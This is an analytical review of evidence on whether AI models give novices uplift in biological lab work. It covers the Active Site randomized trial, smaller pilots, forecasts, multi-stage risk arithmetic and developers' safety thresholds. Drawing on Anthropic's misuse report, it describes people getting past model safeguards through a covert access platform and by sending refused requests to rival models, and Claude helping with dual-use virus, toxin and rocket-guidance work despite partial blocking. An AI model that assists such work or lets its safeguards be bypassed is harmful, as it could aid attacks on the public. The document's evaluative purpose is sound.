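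| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Another model | Averages of 0.4 and 6.6 | No control arm, and one person supplied most of the points |

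## Trials in the laboratory

A written test can't measure steady hands, familiarity with equipment or the ability to recover when a step fails. It also reveals when something has gone wrong, which a beginner in a laboratory may not notice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of how models interpret raw data, describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. To find out whether a model helps people cope with these difficulties, researchers have to give them a laboratory, harmless materials and a goal, and count how many reach it.

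### The pilots

Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both. They cite three, from Anthropic, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the UK's AI Security Institute.

At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. All ten were asked to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes three days. Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

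If the model made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. With five people per group, the model group needs at least four more successes than the control group for the result to be statistically significant. One more person in each group finished on a second attempt, so the gap stayed the same. That makes four with the model and two without, although the paper gives the control group's total as three.

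Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates don't show how many would have finished alone. The pilot was more useful for showing how people work with a model. Some volunteers reported that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the experiment down. A pilot of this size can't measure uplift, but it can find such problems and test whether a task suits a larger trial.

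### How the largest trial worked

The trial by Hong and colleagues was about 15 times as large. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods, though half came from biological fields.

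All participants had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which represents the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave the goal of each task but not the method. Participants had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

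The control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. In an exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

The other group had the same resources plus the current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The group also got new models as they came out, so it had GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

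Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together before assessment. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

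| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

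The absolute difference is more informative than the ratio. The model group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, so a gain of 15 or 20 points is very unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, similarly concludes that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect. But the trial can't exclude a gain of six points, which would have nearly doubled the success rate.

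The nine people who finished, five in one group and four in the other, were probably not typical novices. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have managed both. All nine managed both, as well as cell culture, so the same few able or persistent people seem to have succeeded at everything. The main outcome therefore depends on how many such people each group happened to include.

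None of the nine made a virus from start to finish. The tasks were separate, and the researchers supplied ready-made DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to use DNA they had assembled themselves. The virus can't reproduce by itself, and Active Site considers it simpler to make than influenza. After the study, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had provided made that level unrealistic. This change doesn't favour either group, but it raises the reported success rate for that task.

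### Cell culture and the intermediate steps

The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. The success rate was 68.8 percent with models and 55.3 percent without them, and the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Half of the participants with models had passed by about day 31, compared with about day 45 in the control group, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four.

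Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.025. This result needs some caution because the test looked only for improvement, not harm, which roughly halves the p-value, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. Leaving out people who stopped attending could also make the groups less comparable, although almost equal numbers dropped out of each. Still, the higher success rate, shorter time and fewer attempts all suggest a modest benefit.

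Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had roughly 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. This was similar to the difference between the model and control groups, where participants with a model had about 1.8 times the odds of those without one.

Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group had more people reach each step except the final step of DNA assembly.

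This evidence is weaker than it seems because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task also counts as having completed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps. The result also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. They had registered one milestone per task in advance, and ten people in each group reached the one for virus production. The model group led on the corresponding step in the later analysis only because that analysis used a lower threshold.

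In a separate analysis of how far each person got in each task, the probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Models probably helped people get started and make progress, but it is less clear whether this would have led to more finished work in a longer trial.

### A pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks. It assumes that participants differ in underlying skill, and that the effect of having a language model varies from task to task around a shared average. The estimate for a task with few successes, such as virus production, can then draw on data from a task with many, such as cell culture.

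The estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions are right. For a hypothetical new task that is similar, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that models help at all is about 86 percent.

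The trial's main result was 0.79, though the pooled estimate of 1.42 can be mistaken for it. The pooled estimate favors the model group because that group did better on four of the five tasks. The statistical model attributes the group's lower rate on the full sequence mostly to chance, which is reasonable when the gap is a single person.

However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. It also works best if models help about equally with every task, but they may have helped less with DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong answers. Borrowing from the cell culture results could then make models look more useful for DNA assembly than they were, and nobody can complete the core sequence without that step.

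If 1.42 were the true ratio for the core sequence, models would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 9.4 percent.

### Why the trial was too small

The trial would have been large enough if its planners' expectations had been right. They ran pilot simulations to estimate the success rates and calculated that 150 people would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the expected effect.

| Task | Expected without models | Actual | Expected with models | Actual |
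|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners' forecast was nearly right for cell culture without models, but they greatly overestimated success on the other two tasks. Because a participant had to pass all three, each error made the overall forecast worse. The largest error was for DNA assembly with models, where they expected more than five times the actual success rate.

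The control group's actual success rate was 6.6 percent. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of two (a rise to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of three (a rise to about 17 percent). It would therefore probably have missed a doubling in the number of successful novices.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The 17 virologists gave the highest forecasts, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in other fields, came closest with 8 and 16 percent.

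The virologists overestimated how well the control group would do, an error that has nothing to do with AI. Because they do this work every day, they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups of forecasters could be partly luck.

### Wrong choices before the hands-on work

In DNA assembly, participants first have to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. They can do this entirely at a computer, before the hands-on work starts.

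In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. It looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked this in November 2026 by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recorded what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 whose last attempt could have worked.

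The same 12 successes are 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the trial's low uplift may therefore be partly due to the models' mistakes rather than a lack of manual skill.

The recoding is good evidence that many people failed before the hands-on work could succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41 percent as an upper limit on the share of novices who would succeed if they had the right advice. The 29 were not a random sample. They had worked out the right pieces and method or had recognised good advice, and people who can do that may also be more careful in the laboratory. The other 31 might have succeeded less often even with the right answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether they would have failed anyway.

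Using the last attempt also affects the count. Suppose someone chose correctly in week four, ruined the experiment through poor technique, blamed the choice, and switched to something that could never work. The recoding would count this person as having chosen wrongly. People who succeeded had no reason to switch, so the hands-on success rate would look too high. Someone who found the right combination only on the last day would make the rate look too low, because they would be among the 29 without having had a fair chance to succeed.

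Even without these problems, 29 people is a small group. The 95 percent confidence interval around 41 percent runs from about 26 to 59 percent.

The figure also comes only from people who had models, so it can't measure uplift. In the control group, 14 people finished the task without a model. If the control group chose wrongly just as often, the models' bad advice did no more harm than having no advice, but if it chose correctly more often, the advice led people to choose worse than they would have without it. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models first requested materials sooner, but that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. That measure has the flaw the recoding was meant to fix. Active Site kept notebooks for all participants, so researchers could recode both groups and compare them properly.

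### Was skill or advice the obstacle?

The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) frames the dispute as whether tacit knowledge limits what a would-be attacker can do, and whether AI meaningfully lowers that barrier. The answers affect how much novices could gain from models that give better advice.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship rather than reading. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and a sense of how things should look and feel, which a model trained mainly on text can't easily pass on. Several of the trial's results fit this view. Most people in both groups failed at DNA assembly and virus production. Participants in both groups also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration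 may teach technique better than text does. Of the 29 people who had made the right choices, 17 still failed.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Participants who used models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because the confidence interval includes a substantial benefit and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often.

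Revill and Jefferson, by contrast, argued that changes in information and communication technology have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The popularity of YouTube supports this argument at least as well as it supports Olvera's. If novices can learn a technique from a video without a mentor, an attacker can watch the same video.

The cell culture results are the best evidence that the barrier is lower than many people assumed. Cell culture requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues say this was much more than they expected, although they had assumed 53 percent when planning the trial. Models also seemed to help more with cell culture than with DNA assembly, which depends heavily on a decision made at a computer.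 One would expect the opposite if models could supply facts but not skill.

Still, these novices had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and a fully equipped laboratory. They may have acquired tacit knowledge in the usual way, by practising until they succeeded. The result shows that some of this knowledge is easier to acquire than expected, not that it is unnecessary.

The two explanations also overlap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, points out in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. An experienced biologist would have caught many of these mistakes. The models' errors and the novices' lack of judgement therefore together caused the failures, and correcting either could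 have prevented some of them.

Better models would reduce the need for that judgement, but they may not have enough of it themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave five leading AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, met 40.8 percent of the marking criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had not used it.

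A company, Gamow Labs, made the test, which has only 20 tasks, all from drug discovery and genomics. Choosing what to investigate in a research project is also harder than fixing a standard procedure. But a novice whose experiment has failed also has to decide what to try next, and these results suggest that even recent models may give poor advice then.

A trial could separate the two explanations by adding a third group, as untrained as the model group, that gets written instructions checked by an expert and no model. If everyone in Active Site's model group who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded 41 percent of the time, about 25 people would have finished DNA assembly instead of 12, raising the success rate from 16 to 32 percent. A similar rise with checked instructions would mean that bad advice was a major obstacle, while a rate near 16 percent would mean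 that the obstacle was lack of skill.

Such a trial would need about 108 people in each group, more than Active Site had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 16 and 32 percent. Letting everyone attempt each segment, as Romero-Severson and colleagues propose, would also help. If every participant started the hands-on work with the right materials, researchers could measure the manual skill even of those who had chosen the wrong ones.

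### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. Torres has also said that newer models seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong DNA sequences. This makes a larger uplift more likely in a future trial, but the evidence is about the models' answers, not about what novices would do with them. Models from 2025 had already given novices a large advantage in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, but that advantage didn't carry over to finished laboratory work.

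Active Site has planned a follow-up trial, with results expected in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times. We found no published laboratory trial with 2026 models from either Active Site or the AI Security Institute. The best available evidence on hands-on uplift therefore comes from models more than a year old.

Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the faster written tests can be trusted.

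The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench (an estimated $2.9 million). It also needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such studies, rather than of money. Once researchers have recruited the participants, he says, adding another model is straightforward.

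Righetti also thinks that trials like this one may underestimate what models can do for people in the real world. Many participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model work out why an experiment had failed. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He says that researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect overall.

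After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of a model group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. A repeat of the same size couldn't test these predictions well. It would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point gain over the control group's 6.6 percent. Righetti thinks that kind of result would now be easier to interpret. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 9.4 percent, which the pooled ratio of 1.42 implies, would take about 1,500 people in each group.

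## From a measured effect to an attacker's gain

Suppose a well-run trial finds that novices with a model do better than novices with only the internet. Five further premises must hold before we can conclude that the model makes attacks more likely or worse.

1. The trial's participants resemble the people who would attack.
2. The tasks are the ones that stop attackers now.
3. Help with parts of an attack carries over to the whole.
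4. Attackers would use the model and get past its safeguards.
5. Nothing else already gives them the same help.

Anterola and colleagues write the risk from one type of attack as a product:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. An uplift trial provides evidence about P, usually only part of it. A model could also raise N by convincing people that they could succeed, but no trial measures how many people would try. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models were badly overconfident, so a model might encourage attempts with little chance of working.

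### People and tasks

The main argument for using volunteers as stand-ins for attackers is that developers' lower thresholds in biology concern people with basic technical training, and many trial participants have about that much. But an attacker may also have years to prepare, helpers and a strong motive, which researchers have no ethical way to reproduce in volunteers, who work for a fixed number of hours and can quit. These advantages would improve an attacker's chances both with and without a model, so they could make the uplift larger or smaller. Transformer notes that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it.

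The choice of tasks in the trials is reasonable too, since most of Active Site's novices failed at two of the three core tasks. But history suggests that attackers can get past the laboratory stage and still largely fail. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies such risks, told Transformer that the group hadn't worked out where or how to release it. A better plan could have killed hundreds. This is only one case, and the weapon was chemical, but a trial that ends at the laboratory bench would miss any help a model gave with the release.

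Another case suggests that the difficulty of laboratory work may stop fewer attackers than people assume. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of tacit knowledge by describing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. But making an explosive requires different skills from growing a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

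### Five stages at 30 percent

Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of completing each one. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3 to the power of five, or about 0.24 percent.

| | Chance of completing all five | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.24% | |
| 1.4-fold gain at one stage | 0.34% | 1.4-fold |
| 1.4-fold gain at every stage | 1.31% | 5.4-fold |
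| Any gain, but one stage is impossible | 0% | none |

Gains at successive stages multiply, so a modest 1.4-fold gain at each of five stages produces a large overall gain of about 5.4-fold. But help with four stages doesn't benefit an attacker who can't complete the fifth.

A 1.4-fold gain in the success rate at any one stage multiplies overall success by 1.4, whether the stage is easy or hard. But easy stages have less room for improvement. Raising a stage's success rate from 90 to 100 percent multiplies overall success by only about 1.1.

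Multiplying the gains across stages also magnifies the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues estimated a pooled 1.42-fold gain for a new laboratory task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same ratio applied at all five stages, the interval for the whole attack would run from about 0.2 to more than 120.

Independence is doubtful because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at others. In an extreme case, 30 attackers in every 100 can complete every stage and the other 70 can't complete any. Each stage then has a 30 percent success rate, and so does the whole attack. If a model raised the number of capable attackers from 30 to 42, overall success would rise 1.4-fold, instead of the 5.4-fold expected under independence. Real attackers probably fall between this case and independence. In Active Site's trial, the same nine people passed all three core tasks, which suggests that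 people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others.

Anterola and colleagues define the chance of success at each stage for a given type of attacker who has already completed the earlier stages. Multiplying these chances gives the exact chance of completing every stage, without assuming that the stages are independent. But a trial that tests each task separately doesn't measure these chances. Researchers would have to follow the same people through the whole sequence or ask experts for estimates.

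Attackers may also be able to try again. Someone with a 30 percent chance per attempt and five independent attempts has an 83 percent chance of passing a stage. If a model raises the chance per attempt to 42 percent, the chance of passing rises to 93 percent, only about 1.1 times as high, although the attacker would save time and materials. An attacker may also have several routes through a stage and need only one to work, so the stage is impossible only if every route is. Anterola and colleagues point out that a calculation based on a single route understates the chance of success when there are several.

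### Access and alternatives

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the developers' safety filters switched off, so it measured what people could gain after getting past them. If only one attacker in five got past the filters, and those who did were typical of the rest, the average gain across all attackers, in percentage points, would be a fifth as large.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports the premise that determined people will get access. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to its models, but the operator was back within days. The publication also contains evidence that safeguards work. Anthropic's filters blocked another researcher's high-risk requests on its stronger models, so all of that work took place on its weakest ones. Using a commercial model also leaves a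 record that the company can pass to the authorities, which may deter some attackers. Using an open-weight model leaves no such record with its developer, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

Whether a model helps attackers depends on what they could use instead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the concern about models and biological weapons to a classroom exercise at MIT, where chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. It contrasts that exercise with later controlled studies by OpenAI and RAND, which found little or no benefit over the internet. The more recent written trials found large benefits over the same baseline, so the internet no longer seems as useful as a model for planning and answering questions.

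An attacker whose request is refused by one model may get help from another. A platform that Anthropic banned sent a competitor's model some of the requests that Claude had refused. One company's safeguards may therefore make little difference if its rivals' models are as capable and less strict.

### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

Chan and colleagues argue that uplift differs so much between types of attacker that researchers should model each type separately. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but is still limited by skill and physical work. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills and act on the same information. An insider, such as a laboratory employee, can get around identity checks and monitoring, so a model's safeguards matter less. A state already has experts and equipment, so it gains less relative to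 what it can do without a model.

The figures below are invented, but they show how a large relative gain can be a small absolute one.

| Attacker | Success without a model | With a model | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5-fold | 0.4 points |
| Organised group | 5% | 10% | 2-fold | 5 points |
| Insider | 20% | 26% | 1.3-fold | 6 points |
| State | 60% | 69% | 1.15-fold | 9 points |

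The added harm also depends on the number of attempts. The model would add four successes on average if 1,000 lone actors tried, and half a success if ten organised groups did. The groups could still account for more of the added harm if each of their successes were much worse. A company will concentrate on novices if it looks only at relative gains, and may overlook them if it looks only at absolute gains.

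Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, even in relative terms, because that person can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They think specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new abilities. These judgements are plausible, but Chan and colleagues don't present a trial that compares all the groups on the same tasks. They recommend that future studies report results for each type of user and separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

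### Five cases of suspected misuse

Real cases could provide evidence that trials can't, since the people involved chose their own goals. Anthropic's September 2026 publication describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

| Case | Research | What Claude did |
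|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a virus more harmful, in a funding proposal sent through the covert platform | Blocked the proposal, but later edited related research documents and helped write the platform's software |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| 3 | How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
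| 4 | A collection of venom molecules and software to improve them | Helped build both, largely without being blocked |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the research and progress reports, largely without being blocked |

All five cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The research in the third case aimed to weaken a virus, and the fourth project explicitly aimed to find new medicines. Anthropic found the cases hard to judge because the same work could also help someone who wanted to cause harm.

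The cases are good evidence that skilled researchers want these models enough to get around restrictions. They offer only weak support for any claim of uplift, because nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved without Claude. In the bird flu case, Anthropic itself judged the help limited and mainly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour clearly saves time, but a virologist could presumably have written it anyway, and finishing the application sooner doesn't make the experiment go faster. Anthropic also can't see what happens in the researchers' laboratories, only what they type.

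The cases can't show how common misuse is either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its judgements because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions and some technical details. It says it did share findings from the first case with governments and other AI companies.

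Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attackers hide their intentions, so their conversations look like legitimate research. It cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, in which most of the scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The argument is reasonable, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because an innocent scientist's conversations would look the same as a careful attacker's.

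Evidence from other fields is more direct. In the same publication, Anthropic describes criminals and suspected state groups who used Claude in attacks on real computer networks. In one breach, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These cases also lack a control group, but the attacks had victims, and investigators can compare them with earlier attacks.

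A team in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours team members asked Claude why. They got real help with one part of a weapon, but Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon.

### How developers decide

"We cannot rule out uplift" is a much weaker claim than "we have shown uplift". Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model makes people at least twice as likely to succeed. Its trial finds a 1.5-fold gain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, so the trial neither shows uplift nor rules out a twofold gain. Whether the company adds safeguards depends on whether its policy requires proof of uplift or proof that the gain is less than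 twofold.

That choice also affects how well companies test. If a company must add safeguards unless it can rule out uplift, a larger and more precise trial could help it avoid that expense. But if it adds them only after uplift has been shown, a small trial suits it better, because small trials rarely detect uplift.

A threshold also reduces a gain to a yes or a no, so readers learn little about its size. With a threshold of two, gains of 1.9 and 2.1 get different answers even if no trial could distinguish them, while gains of 2.1 and 20 get the same answer.

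To decide whether a model reaches its "High" level in biology, OpenAI compares the help the model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, according to Anterola and colleagues. This fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in risk from going unnoticed, but a model can reach the level even if several others already offer the same help. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but treated it as High as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

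The evidence for GPT-5 included assessments by outside experts and OpenAI's long-form biology questions, on which scores had become too high to be informative. For GPT-5.5, the Virology Capabilities Test score is the easiest part of the evidence to check because SecureBio ran the test itself. To check the long-form results, an outside body would need OpenAI's private questions, the marking scheme and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

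Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher, CB-2, concerns help for more capable groups that could cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has provisionally treated CB-1 as reached, as a precaution. In April 2026 it did the same for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and judged that neither had reached CB-2.

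These findings depend heavily on interpretation, as Anthropic's own explanation shows. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that the wording of CB-2, read literally, might already cover Opus 4.7 and many other models, since they give "significant help" to people doing such work. It rejected the literal reading because it doesn't match the risk the company had in mind, and it expects to revise the wording. That may be sensible, but a company that interprets its own threshold after seeing the results has a lot of freedom to choose the answer.

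For Mythos Preview, the evidence included the expert planning trial, in which no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. But the model also did better than three-quarters of the human participants on a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, an ability Anthropic regards as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. Outsiders can't repeat either test from what the company has published. An independent institute could still check the conclusion if Anthropic gave it the plans, the experts' marks and the rules for interpreting them.

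Google DeepMind has a threshold similar in meaning to OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, but in November 2025 the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The model may have been less capable than its rivals, or Google may have used different tests or required stronger evidence. The published findings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Acting without proof

The case for precaution rests on the size of the possible loss. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $100 million a year in lost research and inconvenience, and a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by 0.01 percentage points. No trial could detect such a small change, so a company that waited for proof might not act before an attack happened.

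Critics can reply that this argument would justify safeguards on almost any model, whatever its test results, which would leave little point in testing. Anthropic's account of its own models partly answers this, because test results did affect how much the company restricted them. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it gave them lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at novices. It no longer has that assurance for its newest models and restricts a wide range of biological questions on some of them.

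Those restrictions also block questions from people working on vaccines and treatments. Anthropic concludes that filters can't identify a user's intentions in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would help vetted scientists, but they would give the company more control over who can do this research, and they wouldn't stop a trusted insider from misusing those capabilities.

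Weak tests can make models seem safer or more dangerous than they are. Brent and McKelvey warn that assessments based on poor benchmarks and an exaggerated view of tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. But a benchmark that nearly every new model passes can create unnecessary alarm, and people may start to ignore its warnings.

Some older tests can still be useful if researchers look at individual questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but some harder ones still separate the best models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. These gains are better evidence of growing capability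 than a rising average score, but the link to real risks is still unproven.

### Reporting standards and common thresholds

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The resulting checklist has 28 items in six groups, although some items are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated graders.

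| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would show or rule out a dangerous capability |
| Test construction and scoring | Number of questions, scoring method and quality checks |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards and methods used |
| Model performance | Average score, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were and how their test differed |
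| Interpretation | What would disprove the conclusion, and who disagreed |

Several disputes over earlier tests would be easier to settle with this information. Under the standard, a report would have to say which results would count as dangerous, which OpenAI didn't do for its gpt-oss study. It would also have to say how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, which matters because a rushed team is more likely to miss something.

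When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. This works only if the body has enough expertise and access to disagree with the company. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could describe a bad test perfectly and meet every requirement. Its main checklist applies to benchmarks, and it gives only preliminary guidance for uplift trials, where missing confidence intervals have been a particular problem.

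*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. Developers wrote the reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows what they disclosed without it but doesn't show how well they would comply with it.

Better reporting would still leave each company free to set its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. In cybersecurity, they would require stronger safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget has a success rate distinguishable from zero on the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met this condition in April 2026. GPT-5.5 also triggered OpenAI's own formal threshold. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no formal threshold, because Anthropic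 had none for cybersecurity. Anthropic still says its Mythos models have several safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work.

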